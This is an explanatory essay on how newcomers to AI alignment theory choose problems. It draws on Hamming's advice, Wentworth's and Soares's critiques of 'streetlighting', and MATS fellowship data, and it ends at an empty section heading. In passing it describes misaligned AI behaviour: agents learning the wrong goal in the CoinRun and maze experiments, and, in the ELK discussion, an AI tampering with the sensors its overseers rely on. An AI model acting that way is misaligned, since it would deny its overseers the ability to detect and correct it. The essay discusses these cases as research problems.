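# Teaching junior theorists to find the hard part of the alignment problem

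## What "the hard part" means and why newcomers are taught to look for it

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users want, including when the system is more capable than they are. Research ranges from experiments on commercial chatbots to pure mathematics, and researchers disagree about which problems matter most. Many of them speak of "the hard part", meaning the difficulty they think any successful approach must overcome. Some senior researchers tell the people they mentor to leave easier problems alone and look for the hard part, but others think this is poor advice for a beginner.

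People who talk about "the hard part" usually mean a problem that any solution to alignment would have to deal with, so a research programme that never addresses it cannot be a solution, however well it goes. Few mean that it is the only obstacle. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, used "hard bit" in this way. For Soares, the hard bit is that a system's capabilities start to generalise widely while its alignment does not. Soares went through other researchers' proposals to explain why the field was neglecting this problem. Someone else would name a different problem.

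### Outer and inner alignment

To train a modern AI model, engineers choose an objective, which is a rule for scoring what the model does, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to raise the score. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) identifies two ways this can go wrong. The objective may differ from what the programmers intended, and preventing this is the problem of *outer alignment*. The trained system may also pursue something other than the objective, and preventing this is the problem of *inner alignment*.

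As an example of an outer failure, suppose a company wants a model that gives true answers, and scores it by how much human raters like its answers. A false answer that the raters cannot catch scores as high as a true one. A model could therefore maximise its score and still not do what the company wanted.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an inner alignment failure in CoinRun, a simple video game, in which an agent kept its skill but used it for the wrong goal. The agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else, so there was little wrong with the objective. But in every training level the coin was at the far right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent dodged enemies and obstacles as well as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of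 the level.

"Run to the right" was also a guess about that goal. An agent that sought out tall walls would have behaved the same way in training, and the team had to do further experiments to tell the two apart. Hubinger and colleagues also defined the inner alignment problem more narrowly, as a problem with trained systems that search through possible actions or plans for the ones that do best by some internal standard. Watching the coin agent play does not reveal whether it does this. They also allowed that developers might find a way to stop such systems from arising. If that worked, inner alignment would be a real difficulty that a successful approach could avoid, and so not "the hard part" in the sense above.

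### Why theory gets so little feedback

Langosco and colleagues found that their agent pursued the coin far more reliably once just 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random spot. They could find this fix because the failure was easy to see, did no harm, and left them free to train again. Alignment theorists worry mostly about much stronger systems, for which some of those conditions may not hold. An experiment on a present model can make a claim about such a system more or less likely, but it can't settle the claim, because the dispute is about what changes as systems get stronger.

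Theoretical ideas about alignment can sometimes be tested in experiments. Hubinger and colleagues described an imaginary agent that learns to navigate mazes in which all the doors are red, and asked whether it would later look for doors or for red things. Langosco and colleagues built a maze experiment based on a related suggestion of Hubinger's. They trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. The experiment shows that an agent can learn a different goal from the one intended, but not how often this would happen in a system that plans, or how such a system would respond to people trying to correct it.

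A junior theorist spends the day writing definitions, proving things about them, proposing schemes for training or checking an AI system, and looking for arguments that a proposed scheme would fail. The theory projects at MATS, a mentored research fellowship through which many newcomers enter the field, show some of the range. Abram Demski has fellows work on when one learning process with limited computing power should come to trust another. Richard Ngo wants an account of agency that still works for agents who model, threaten and merge with each other. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, looks for systematic explanations of how a neural network produces its behaviour. Projects under Dan Murfet and Jesse Hoogland include proving that certain sampling methods converge, alongside more experimental work.

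These theorists do get some feedback on their proofs, and a colleague may find an error the same afternoon. The colleague cannot so easily check whether the definition in the theorem's first line describes any machine that someone will build. MATS warns applicants to its theory track that "the right formalization is itself part of the work". Some theorists look for outside checks where they can. In one MATS stream, on how an AI system might prove that its outputs are correct, researchers often pair a theorem with an experiment and test their intuitions on tiny models.

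The field also has no agreed list of open problems for newcomers to work from. John Wentworth, an independent alignment theorist, wrote in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021) that researchers lack the right frames for thinking about the subject, let alone the answers. He compared it with optics before Newton, when, according to the historian Thomas Kuhn, each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations and could choose fairly freely which observations to explain. A graduate student in an established science can rely on a supervisor's grant, a literature and a stream of experimental results to rule out bad topics. In alignment theory, choosing a topic depends much more on judgement, which a newcomer has not yet had the chance to develop.

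### Where newcomers learn to choose

Newcomers mostly learn from mentors how to look for the hard part. In interviews, seven current and former MATS mentors described what they had valued and missed in the people they supervised in the summer and autumn of 2022. They wanted mentees to have strong, concrete models of AI safety, roughly a worked-out picture of what would go wrong and why, and thought such models were hard to come by. They disagreed about how to develop them. One mentor saw no good substitute for working closely with someone who already had such models, while others thought a person had to spend a long time thinking about the problem alone.

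The same mentors said that many mentees lost heart when they did not find a promising direction quickly, or when their first one or two directions failed. Many also did not know what to do when stuck, and wasted time they could have saved by asking a colleague. This evidence is thin, since it comes from seven people describing two early cohorts, but it matters for the advice to go straight to the hard part. Most directions there fail, so someone who gives up after two will not last long.

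In Wentworth's experience, the most common mistake among people entering the field was probably having no model at all of the main bottlenecks to alignment, or of how their own work would help with them.

Much of this teaching now happens at MATS, which began as SERI MATS. The programme's pages list 31 fellows and 7 mentors for *Summer 2022*, its first full-scale cohort, 98 fellows and 57 mentors for *Summer 2025*, and 120 fellows and 100 mentors for *Summer 2026*. In 2026 MATS moved to three cohorts a year and counted 527 alumni. By its own figures, 80% of those who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security. Fellows spend ten to twelve weeks in Berkeley or London on a stipend, see their mentor for at least an hour a week, and can apply to stay on for another six to twelve months.

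Each stream at MATS has its own research agenda, usually the mentor's, so applicants who pick a stream have already left much of the choice of research to someone else. How much choice remains depends on the stream. Demski talks through topics with fellows and aims to settle on one by the second week. The Anthropic mentors listed in MATS's *Autumn 2026* pitch projects at the start, and fellows get about a week to try some out. In another autumn stream, on scheming by AI systems, the mentors set the direction. By contrast, Lee Sharkey, who works on reverse-engineering neural networks, tells MATS applicants that fellows will not be ordered to work on a particular direction, because they do better research when they care about it.

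Only a minority of fellows do theory, though the exact share is unclear. Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's two executive directors, gave a breakdown in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. About 27% of the programme then worked on evaluations, which test what models can and will do, 26% on interpretability, which studies what goes on inside them, and 18% on overseeing and controlling models. Another 12% worked on "agency", a category that includes agent foundations (theoretical work on what agency, goals and optimisation are), research on cooperation between AI systems, and some other topics. Kidd did not specify whether the shares counted mentors or fellows.

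According to *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of an unsigned 2026 analysis of MATS's selection process, 2,203 people applied for summer 2026 and 126 received offers. Of those 126, 36 had ticked Theory as an interest and 107 had ticked Empirical. Applicants could tick several boxes, so at most 29% of the offers went to future theorists. Only 19 offers went to people who had not ticked Empirical, so at least 17 of the 36 were open to doing experiments instead.

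The streams for the winter 2027 cohort also suggest that few MATS fellows do mainly theoretical work. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists six streams under Theory and more than thirty under Empirical. Four of the six are listed under both, and only ARC and Ngo are under Theory alone. The share of fellows doing mainly theoretical work is therefore probably closer to a tenth than a quarter.

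Newcomers have other ways into the field. Dovetail, a small agent foundations group, has run a ten-week fellowship with the possibility of a further year. Wentworth worked on grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that in 2021 was the main source of money for this sort of independent research. Wentworth could write a grant application in about a day, but had no template for deciding what to work on. Wentworth reported that applicants still usually needed either a reference from someone the fund's managers trusted or writing that showed a grasp of the alignment problem and a real strategy for working on it.

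Nobody has measured well whether any of these arrangements improves a newcomer's choice of problems. In the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, fellows rated their own improvement on a ten-point scale. They reported average gains of 1.93 points in breadth of knowledge, 1.53 in depth of technical skill, 1.35 in "research taste" (the sense of which problems and approaches are worth pursuing), and 1.25 in explaining how their research would do any good. The two items closest to judgement came last, though the differences are small and the ratings are the fellows' own. Mentors' ratings can identify a strong fellow, but they are a poor guide to whether a fellow who executes well also chooses problems well. In *MATS fellow selection* (2026), the overview of the admissions analysis, a single factor for overall quality accounts for 60–70% of the variation in mentors' ratings, and the four separate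 scores rise and fall together.

### The streetlight, and three kinds of advice

*The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) opens with an old joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but searches for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. Wentworth uses it to diagnose what most alignment researchers are doing. *Streetlighting* means working on a problem because it is easy to make progress on, and not because solving it would help. The term depends on a researcher's reasons, so two people could run the same experiment and only one of them be streetlighting. Noam Chomsky has told the joke about science in general, with the milder moral that scientists can only look where the light is.

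Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who has mentored about 60 MATS fellows, offers a rule that tries to respect both points. He first asks which problems stand in the way of a good situation by the time AI reaches human-level generality, then keeps those that are tractable to study on today's models. MATS's theory track is based on the assumption that scaling up current empirical techniques will not settle some of the hardest questions, including those about agency, optimisation and trust. Nanda's second step discards some of the most important problems if this assumption is right, but if it is wrong, the theory track has capable mathematicians working without empirical feedback for no good reason.

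A newcomer who asks around will hear three sorts of advice:

- Go to the hard part, because work that avoids it will not add up to a solution.
- Start where you have traction, meaning a next step that could succeed or fail informatively, because you learn to judge problems by making progress on some.
- Distrust any mentor's claim to know what the hard part is, because it may be no more than that mentor's way of framing the subject.

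## Hamming's question about important problems, and the condition he attached

Researchers who send newcomers to the hard part of the alignment problem often borrow their terms from Richard Hamming, a mathematician who worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories from the 1940s to the 1970s. Hamming gave his talk *You and Your Research* many times, including at the research company Bellcore in March 1986, and later rewrote it as a textbook chapter. Hamming (1986) complained that most scientists spend most of their time on work they do not expect to matter.

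### The chemistry table

*The Hamming Question* (Raemon, 2019), a page on the forum LessWrong, quotes the best-known passage from the talk's transcript. Hamming joined a table of chemists in the Bell Labs dining hall and asked them what the important problems in their field were. After a week or so he asked which important problems they were working on. Later he asked why they were at Bell Labs doing their work if it was not important and would not lead to anything important. The chemists stopped welcoming him, and he had to find somewhere else to eat.

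Hamming made the remark in the spring. In the autumn one of the chemists, Dave McCall, told him that he had thought about it all summer and that, although he hadn't changed his research, he thought the exercise had been worthwhile. McCall became head of his department a couple of months later and eventually joined the National Academy of Engineering. Hamming never heard of the others at the table again, which he attributed to their inability to ask themselves the question.

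This is very weak evidence that the question works, as a commenter on *The Hamming Question* pointed out. It is one case, the man kept his old research topic, and nothing links his summer of thinking to his promotion. A 2016 handbook from the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, nevertheless expands the story. It credits Hamming with inspiring colleagues to rededicate their careers, but the passage names none of them.

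The handbook's version also merges the questions into one conversation that ends "So, why aren't you working on that?" This leaves out part of Hamming's last question, which allowed for work that would *lead to* something important. Hamming said that famous scientists, such as the Nobel laureate Walter Brattain, came to feel they could work only on great problems, and so stopped planting the acorns that grow into oaks. He recommended working on small problems that seem able to grow. Anyone who cites Hamming to talk a beginner out of a small problem should therefore first ask what it might grow into.

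### A reasonable attack

Hamming warned his audience to be careful with the word "important". While he was at Bell Labs, nobody there worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, though success at any of them would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize and any sum of money. In the transcript he says these are not important problems, because nobody has an attack on them. He says a problem is important because "you have a reasonable attack" on it.

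Hamming did not define a reasonable attack, but a plausible way to start seems to be enough. If researchers already had to know how to solve the problem, there would be little research left to do. In the textbook version, a problem is important "partly because there is a possible attack on it", so it needs both a possible attack and a worthwhile result, and a very large result might make up for a weak attack. The transcript is worded less carefully. Taken literally, it gives consequences no weight, so any puzzle with an obvious first step would count as important, which Hamming can't have meant.

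Elsewhere in the talk, Hamming told a story about Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who once shared an office with him. Shannon wanted a way to send messages reliably over a noisy line. A code turns each message into a string of symbols, and a good code makes the strings different enough that the receiver can tell them apart even when noise corrupts some symbols. According to Hamming, Shannon did not know how to design a good code, so he made one up at random, got stuck, and then asked how well the *average* random code would do.

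Shannon proved that, at any transmission rate below a limit set by the line, the probability that a receiver misreads a message, averaged over random codes, falls below any positive number ε if the strings are long enough. If every code had an error probability of at least ε, the average would be at least ε too, so at least one code must have an error probability below ε. The proof does not identify that code, but it shows that there is one to look for.

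Hamming offered this as an example of courage. It is also an example of finding an attack on a problem by changing the question. Hamming had done something similar. In the early days of computing, programmers wrote in raw binary, and he realised that Bell Labs would never give him the large staff he needed to program that way. After some weeks he asked why the machine should not handle the details of programming, and this took him to a frontier of computer science.

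Hamming wrote that most great scientists keep in mind 10 to 20 basic problems that they do not know how to solve. They work on other things, but when they find a clue to one of these problems, they drop their other work to pursue it. Hamming kept Friday afternoons, about a tenth of his working time, for large questions such as how computers would change science.

### Wentworth's version

In March 2022 Wentworth turned Hamming's opening question into a written exercise, *Research Hamming Questions*. The reader sets a timer for at least two minutes, lists the most important problems in the field, and then does the same for a series of related questions. For one, the reader considers what a perfected version of the field would have achieved and what stands in the way. Another is about what the field cannot yet measure, since new measures, from the thermometer to Shannon's entropy, have often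 helped a stuck field advance. Others are about where two good models seem to contradict each other, and which concept everyone finds central but nobody can define well, as with causality before Judea Pearl's work. Another uses the analogy of pica, a condition in which someone short of iron may crave ice, to prompt the reader to identify which of the field's activities merely resemble help with its main problems.

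The exercise ends with Hamming's two follow-up questions but leaves out his condition about a reasonable attack. Several of the variations could still help a researcher find one, because "we cannot measure this" or "these two results conflict" gives them more to work with than "alignment is unsolved".

One reader, then finishing a PhD, posted a full set of answers. The barriers they listed included not knowing what agents are, what alignment means, or how to prove the right kinds of theorem. Asked which concepts still needed a proper definition, the reader wrote "Corrigibility" three times. (A corrigible AI system is one that lets people correct it or shut it down.) Under pica, the reader listed the field's work on having machines learn human values and their own earlier work on penalising AI systems for their impact on the world. The answers are frank and rather bleak. They mostly identify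 confusions, and the reader would still need to work out what to do next.

Wentworth's training programme at SERI MATS tried to fill that gap. According to a participant's account, *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* (2022), the Hamming questions came in the sixth and last week. Participants spent five minutes on each group of questions, used their answers to make plans the next day, and presented the plans to Wentworth for criticism the day after that. The participant found the questions very useful but could not produce a great plan, mostly because of uncertainty about how to divide time between learning and research.

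An earlier round of such feedback sessions led Wentworth to write *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (July 2022). Its first rule is "Tackle the Hamming Problems, Don't Avoid Them". In Wentworth's experience, by far the most common failure among people who call themselves alignment researchers is to look for clever ways around the hard parts. Most often they propose to align a future AI without understanding the hard parts themselves, then hand those parts to it. Others argue that there is no time to solve the hard parts, or go into recruiting in the hope that someone else will. Wentworth admitted that these were not the most charitable summaries. Whether people do this because they flinch or because of what the field selects for is a separate question.

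The charge about future AI is fair against a plan that does not explain how anyone would check the AI's answers, because someone who doesn't understand a problem will struggle to tell a sound solution from a merely convincing one. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* describes a more careful plan. The speaker is most hopeful about automating research that people can check by experiment or formal methods, and expects the results to help automate the more conceptual research afterwards. Calling this plan avoidance does not answer its argument about which work should come first. But the plan is less reassuring for a junior theorist, whose work is mostly conceptual and therefore harder to check.

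Wentworth also gave a rule of thumb for recognising the hard parts, which is that a problem that seems pretty solvable probably isn't one. His examples were understanding agency better in general and understanding what goes on inside neural networks. The rule fits poorly with the name "Hamming problem", because Hamming didn't count a problem as important if nobody could see a way to start on it, while Wentworth treats having no idea how to solve a problem as a sign of having found the right one. A problem can meet both rules only if nobody knows how to solve it but somebody knows how to start.

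### Does alignment pass Hamming's test?

One commenter on *Research Hamming Questions* quoted the missing condition and suggested that alignment as a whole was the right size to be an important problem in Hamming's sense, but that any particular approach to it was too small. Another replied that a particular approach, such as corrigibility or agent foundations, was the reasonable attack that Hamming required. If those approaches did not qualify, Hamming would not consider alignment an important problem.

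It is a strange conclusion to reach about something that might decide whether people survive, but it does follow. Antigravity would matter enormously too.

Treating corrigibility as the attack avoids the conclusion, but naming an approach is not enough, since a would-be inventor of antigravity can name one too. The approach has to help researchers make progress, and corrigibility does this better than it first appears. The PhD student who could not define it had recently written about how corrigibility is often impossible for an agent that maximises reward. The next researcher can use a negative result like that to decide which assumption to try dropping.

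The respondent in the thread accepted that approaches are attacks, but added that Hamming's scheme does not quite suit a field without a paradigm, meaning a shared account of what the questions are and what would count as an answer. This objection has some merit, because Bell Labs physicists could agree that they had no attack on time travel only because they agreed on much of physics. Alignment researchers agree on much less, so one researcher's failure to see an attack is weaker evidence that none exists. But a field that drops Hamming's condition for this reason also loses its protection against spending ten years on a problem as unapproachable as antigravity.

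The same reply pointed to Hamming's stories about Shannon and about programming for ways to find an attack. It also suggested picking something that would be easy if you really understood what was going on, and trying to do it. The aim is to learn from the attempt, though solving the problem would be nice too. A good candidate, from one of the PhD student's answers, is to train a simulated robot to do between two and ten jumping jacks in each episode and be sure that it would still do so after training. This should be simple if you really understand how training shapes what a system aims at, but the student thought it would take more effort than it should.

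A commenter on *The Hamming Question* argued that alignment had no reasonable attack by Hamming's standard, but that the stakes were so great that people had to try anyway, using whatever approach was most reasonable by comparison. This replaces Hamming's test with a judgment about consequences, which may be right, but the case then depends on how much a small chance of success is worth. Another commenter observed that in most of science a neglected problem can wait. Hamming's habit of keeping problems in mind until a clue appears depends on that. A theorist who expects dangerous AI systems soon cannot count on having the time, although a deadline doesn't make an attack any easier to find.

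### One theorist, two projects

Hamming's condition can be read as a filter, in which you rule out the problems you have no way to attack and choose the most important of the rest. It can also be read as an instruction to start by finding an attack when an important problem lacks one. The talk supports both readings, since nobody at Bell Labs looked for a way to attack antigravity, but Shannon, who was stuck, kept going until he found a question he could answer.

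Suppose a junior theorist has twelve weeks and could either define corrigibility or define a measure of how far an input lies from a model's training data. The measure comes from a dispute in the comments on *Focus on the Hardest Part First*. The post argues that if a research agenda needs solutions to A, B and C, work on a pleasant A is wasted if C proves impossible. A commenter replied that most useful progress would come from tractable pieces such as this measure. The commenter took C to be the general problem of getting one party to act faithfully for another, and said the whole world economy has failed to solve it. The post's author objected that this described basically all of alignment, and that the other pieces did not add up to a solution without it.

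Using the condition as a filter, the theorist would choose the measure, because a candidate definition takes a week to work out and the theorist can then try to prove things about it and test it on a small network. The theorist can only partly answer Hamming's last question, about where the project will lead. A system that flags unfamiliar inputs might have caught the CoinRun agent when the coin moved, but it might not catch a more capable system that misbehaves on inputs that look ordinary. If the theorist doubts that the measure would lead anywhere, neither project passes the filter and the search starts again. Corrigibility goes on the list of problems to keep in mind.

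A theorist who treats the condition as an instruction would take corrigibility and spend the first weeks looking for a way to attack the problem. The theorist could start from the negative result about reward maximisers and ask which of its assumptions a real system might break, or start from the jumping jacks. Another option is to try to prove that no system can be corrigible in some precise sense, because a failed proof often shows where the definition is wrong. Once the theorist has a step like this, corrigibility meets the condition too.

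So the two readings give different advice only while the theorist has no reasonable attack, and they disagree about how long to keep looking for one. Hamming didn't say how long. He had a permanent job and could wait years for a clue, whereas a fellow with twelve weeks might sensibly search for three and then turn to the measure. A mentor may be able to shorten the search by suggesting a first step. But Hamming said that *you* must have a reasonable attack, and a theorist who can't explain why the mentor's step might work will have trouble choosing the next one when it fails.

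## The case for sending newcomers straight to the hard part

A theorist who can't find a reasonable attack on an important problem will usually move to a different one, and Hamming's condition seems to allow it. Some senior alignment researchers think so many people have done this that hardly anyone is working on the central difficulty. They expect this to continue unless somebody deliberately counters it, because easier problems bring in results and grants, and because people easily overlook what they have avoided.

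### How few people work on it

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares asked whether each of about a dozen proposals would deal with the hard bit if it succeeded on its own terms. One was to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they were planning to deceive anyone. Soares replied that nobody knows how to keep a highly capable system aimed at any chosen goal, even one as simple as making diamonds, and that truth is a much harder target. Someone would need to solve the hard bit before the proposal could work. Most of his discussions of the proposals are dialogues with imaginary versions of the researchers, and he warned that they might misrepresent the real ones.

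In Soares's experience, most newcomers took up plans that missed the problem or studied some local feature of current models. A few did capabilities research to stay close to AI development, and "very few" were attempting the hard problems. Soares predicted "death by problem not assailed" for the field as a whole, but thought interpretability was an exception that was getting the effort it deserved.

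Soares was glad that some people were looking for ways around the hard bit, but complained that almost nobody was trying to go through it. The case for trying holds even if each attempt will probably fail. Soares expected Wentworth's research agenda to fail, even though it was one of the few that seemed to attack the right problem. Soares would have been hopeful about a hundred such agendas if they were fairly independent. If each independent agenda had a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds would be 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 10% for five agendas and 87% for a hundred.

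The 87% figure holds only if the agendas fail for unrelated reasons. If a mentor sends ten newcomers to the same hard part and describes it to each of them in the same way, they will make fewer than ten independent attempts.

### Why easy work would persist

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), Wentworth tried to explain the neglect. Wentworth had hoped that alignment would gain a paradigm and then progress much faster, but now called that hope "basically dead" because most researchers were streetlighting, or working on easy problems instead of the hard ones.

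Much of the explanation is a selection effect. Alice and Bob, two imaginary computer science graduates from a middling university, enter the field through MATS or a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows rather than what a human would believe. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. After a few months Alice understands why ELK is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress on it, and moves to technical governance. Bob has some small but tangible results and feels he is making progress, so he continues, and funders keep paying him. Anyone can see that he has produced something, but it is very hard to measure whether he has made human survival more likely. If this happens often enough, most of the people left in the field will be working on easy problems.

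Wentworth thinks AI companies choose their safety strategies in a similar way. In his example, a chief executive who wants to win the race to build human-level AI consults two safety thinkers. One believes that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. The other holds views that, read generously, might sometimes permit racing. The company adopts a version of the second thinker's views that is even friendlier to racing.

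The arrangements for newcomers make the story of Alice and Bob plausible. MATS (2026) tells applicants that fellows who want to stay on after their first twelve weeks need their mentor's endorsement and a favourable blind review of their work so far. That work has included a research plan and a poster, and someone who had spent the time learning why ELK is hard might struggle to fill a poster. About 75% of fellows continue, though, so the filter isn't severe. Publications matter too. In the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, over 60% of fellows still saw their publication record as an obstacle at the end of the programme.

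Several people described similar pressures in the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*. One had stopped grinding out papers and was much happier, but would have stopped sooner if short grants had not made visible progress so important. Another had tried the hard version of the problem several times, for months at a time, while isolated and unfunded, and had burned out each time. A defender of MATS agreed that newcomers should not have to write competitive grant applications so early, and wanted some of them to have a year or two of unconditional funding.

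Admissions show less sign of such a filter. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 5.2% of summer 2026 applicants interested in theory received offers, compared with 6.4% of those interested in empirical work. This is a crude test, because the two groups overlap and plenty of theory avoids the hard part. But any strong selection for easy problems probably happens after people enter the field, as in Wentworth's story.

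Another reason for the neglect appears in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (November 2025), by a theorist who writes as tsvibt and spent about a decade on those problems. The most important ones tend to be illegible, meaning roughly that other people can't easily see what the problem is or whether anyone is making progress on it. Someone who works on them can therefore expect less funding and fewer jobs, mentors and collaborators. A junior theorist can't avoid this difficulty by turning to mathematics, because tsvibt thinks that someone who discusses only "nice, empirical, mathematical things" is still working on what is easy to study instead of the hard part.

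tsvibt admitted to giving no evidence for this advice. Even if it is right, it doesn't tell a funder whom to support, because confused work is often illegible too. One commenter on Wentworth's post suggested that funders forecast how much MIRI will like a piece of research when asked in five years' time. That would only help funders who already trust MIRI's judgement.

### Whether the easy work is useless

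Selection cannot show that Bob is wasting his time, because he would get results and stay whether debate helps to align powerful systems or is a dead end. Wentworth grants in *The Field of AI Alignment* that the easy things may turn out to be the right things to work on. Alice's departure is equally poor evidence that she had found the hard part, since people also give up on problems that are impossible or badly posed.

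The charge that most alignment researchers are streetlighting therefore has to rest on arguments about what they are doing. Wentworth did not make those arguments in the post, because answering every researcher's defence would have taken hundreds of pages. For the arguments, Wentworth linked to an earlier series of his own, *Why Not Just…*, and to Soares's post on various plans.

But Soares counts ELK among the plans that miss the hard bit. In the version Soares discusses, developers train a second system alongside the main one to read out what the main one knows. Soares expected the second system to stop working just when the main system's abilities took off, and thought the plan mostly assumed the hard problem away. By that standard, Alice, Wentworth's example of someone defeated by a core problem, wasn't working on the hard part either.

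A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* thought Wentworth was massively overconfident about ELK and debate. The familiar theoretical objections describe worst cases, and nobody has proved that a patchwork of partial methods must fail. The commenter would have dropped both directions if such a proof existed. That seems a reasonable standard for abandoning a research direction altogether, but a mentor deciding where to place one newcomer has to rely on much weaker evidence.

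Wentworth offered a more usable test in the same discussion. Solving the rest of the alignment problem may require changing several things about how AI systems work, and nobody can yet predict which. Work passes the test if it would still be relevant after those changes. Wentworth thought most attempts to align systems built with current methods fail this test, but that interpretability does better. Wentworth called 90% of interpretability work "crap", usually because of streetlighting, but thought the area would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have.

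That is a large exception. Interpretability, which Wentworth and Soares both partly endorse, featured in 52% of the fellows' presentations, according to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. Whatever selection was happening in that cohort had not driven people away from everything the two men considered promising. Wentworth could still object to most of the individual projects, but he would have to argue against each one separately.

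### The flinch

Wentworth didn't think selection explained everything, because newcomers usually drift towards easy problems of their own accord. Wentworth's example is Carol, who starts to study ELK and realises that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In extreme cases nobody could detect a problem, so nobody could fix it or train the system to avoid it. Carol briefly wonders whether a solution could work without relying on accurate sensors. Wentworth considers this her first thought about the real core of ELK. Within seconds she sees that she has nowhere to start and turns back to something easier.

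On this account she flinches first and finds her reasons later. *The Field of AI Alignment* gives four common ones:

- She adds an assumption that simplifies the problem, and claims that the problem is impossible without it.
- She says that she isn't trying to solve the full problem, but hopes the easier version will be useful progress.
- She says that her work is only meant to help with near-term AI systems, which will hopefully solve the harder problems.
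- She just doesn't think about whether the easier problems bring anyone closer to aligning a superintelligent system. The people around her act as if her work is useful, and that is enough. Wentworth considers this the most common of the four.

Wentworth thinks arguing someone out of one of these reasons is useless, because they will quickly find another. But a person could give the second or third reason after careful thought, and it could be true. If a mentor treats every such reason as a symptom, the newcomer has no way to show that the mentor is mistaken. The fourth doesn't require a flinch, since someone who has never asked whether their work helps can't have turned away from the answer. A mentor could ask them whether it does, which is much easier than curing a reflex.

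The evidence that people flinch is anecdotal. Wentworth mentioned a workshop where people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* on the first try, which apparently produced the first kind of rationalisation very reliably. In the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*, one person doubted that Carol's story happens, because people in the field win approval for pointing out new difficulties like sensor tampering. Another was sure it does, and wrote that five years earlier people would say more or less openly that the real problems were too difficult and that they needed to eat and have friends. Avoiding the real problems for those reasons sounds more like a decision than a reflex, and better funding might change it.

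Someone who teaches people how to think sometimes tried to deliberately lead students to a blank wall. The students usually went quiet, even though they were supposed to think aloud, and the teacher took this as a sign that they had begun to do real mental work. So at least some people stay at the wall when a teacher leads them there, which is mildly encouraging for mentors.

### Whom to send

Wentworth's remedies start from the idea that people with traction on a hard problem have little reason to flinch from it and will have some progress to show. Physicists seemed especially likely to get that traction. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth had in mind the sort of people who attended ILIAD, a theory conference on alignment, and saw ways to approach the core problems. Wentworth explained in a comment that their advantage is knowing a lot of applied mathematics, so they can notice when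 part of alignment resembles something they have studied and try the tools that worked there.

The field should therefore recruit people at about the level of a physics postdoc. They wouldn't need a PhD, since Wentworth himself has only an undergraduate degree. These recruits should form a community mostly separate from the existing field, where colleagues would encourage progress on the core problems.

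This is narrower advice than telling every newcomer to go straight to the hard part. Wentworth tried to train people who lacked the background, and concluded that "there just isn't a substitute for years of technical study". If so, most newcomers who went straight to the hard part would end up like Alice. tsvibt doesn't especially recommend trying it either, and thinks it more important to stop research that makes AI more capable. Those who do try should keep a way out, and can do some more legible work alongside. Those who don't want to make the sacrifices involved should say so, rather than take a related job and convince themselves that it addresses the hard parts.

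Wentworth gave no figures to show that physicists do better. One commenter asked whether they make progress on the hard part or only look at it for longer, and whether ILIAD had produced anything half a year later. Another doubted that physics training mattered most and put more weight on a willingness to stay confused for years, as Einstein did before he arrived at relativity.

Wentworth blamed the field's lack of such people mainly on its recruiting. In this account, the field recruited through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and the clubs supplied "pretty standard STEM majors from pretty standard schools". Thomas Kwa, reviewing *The Field of AI Alignment* for LessWrong's retrospective on 2024 posts, replied that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of MATS scholars (now called fellows). Kwa also thought much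 of what Wentworth called streetlighting was sound prioritisation.

A commenter giving MATS's perspective had already disputed the account of recruiting. Only about 20% of scholars in the previous four or so cohorts were undergraduates, and about half were working professionals. Student groups came sixth among the main sources of applicants, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, an online course and two websites.

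MATS's published figures mostly support Kwa. Of the 63 scholars in the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, 38% had at most a bachelor's degree or were still in college, 30% had at most a master's degree or were studying for one, and 28% had or were studying for a PhD. Kidd, in *AI Safety Fieldbuilding*, described the median scholar in the next cohort as a 26-year-old master's student. These scholars were older and better qualified than Wentworth's description suggests. But only 10% of the winter cohort had finished a PhD in any subject, and Wentworth does not think a doctorate in most other technical fields, including machine learning, gives the same general technical skill as one in physics. Wentworth could be wrong about where MATS scholars came from and still be right that few had the background for the hard part.

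One commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment*, a physics PhD student working on field theory, came close to the recruit Wentworth had in mind. The student wanted to help but had no ideas for AI research and feared that MATS would lead to streetlighting. Some commenters recommended MATS anyway, because even if the project turned out to be useless, the student could learn the arguments for different research directions and drop the project afterwards. Another thought that the programme would use up motivation and hope that could have gone into real research, and that the social pressure to do easier work would continue after it ended. Someone also suggested that the student avoid much influence from the existing field, work out the problems of minds and AI from scratch, and discuss them with other physicists. Following that suggestion strictly would leave the student with nobody to point out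 which of their ideas others had already tried.

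## The case for starting where progress is possible, and the costs of the other course

The commenters who told the physics student to try MATS thought that even a useless project would teach something. Other researchers defend easier projects more strongly because they think a newcomer can often do more good on a smaller problem. In their view, working on an important problem helps little if the newcomer makes no progress toward solving it.

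### When the less important problem is the better choice

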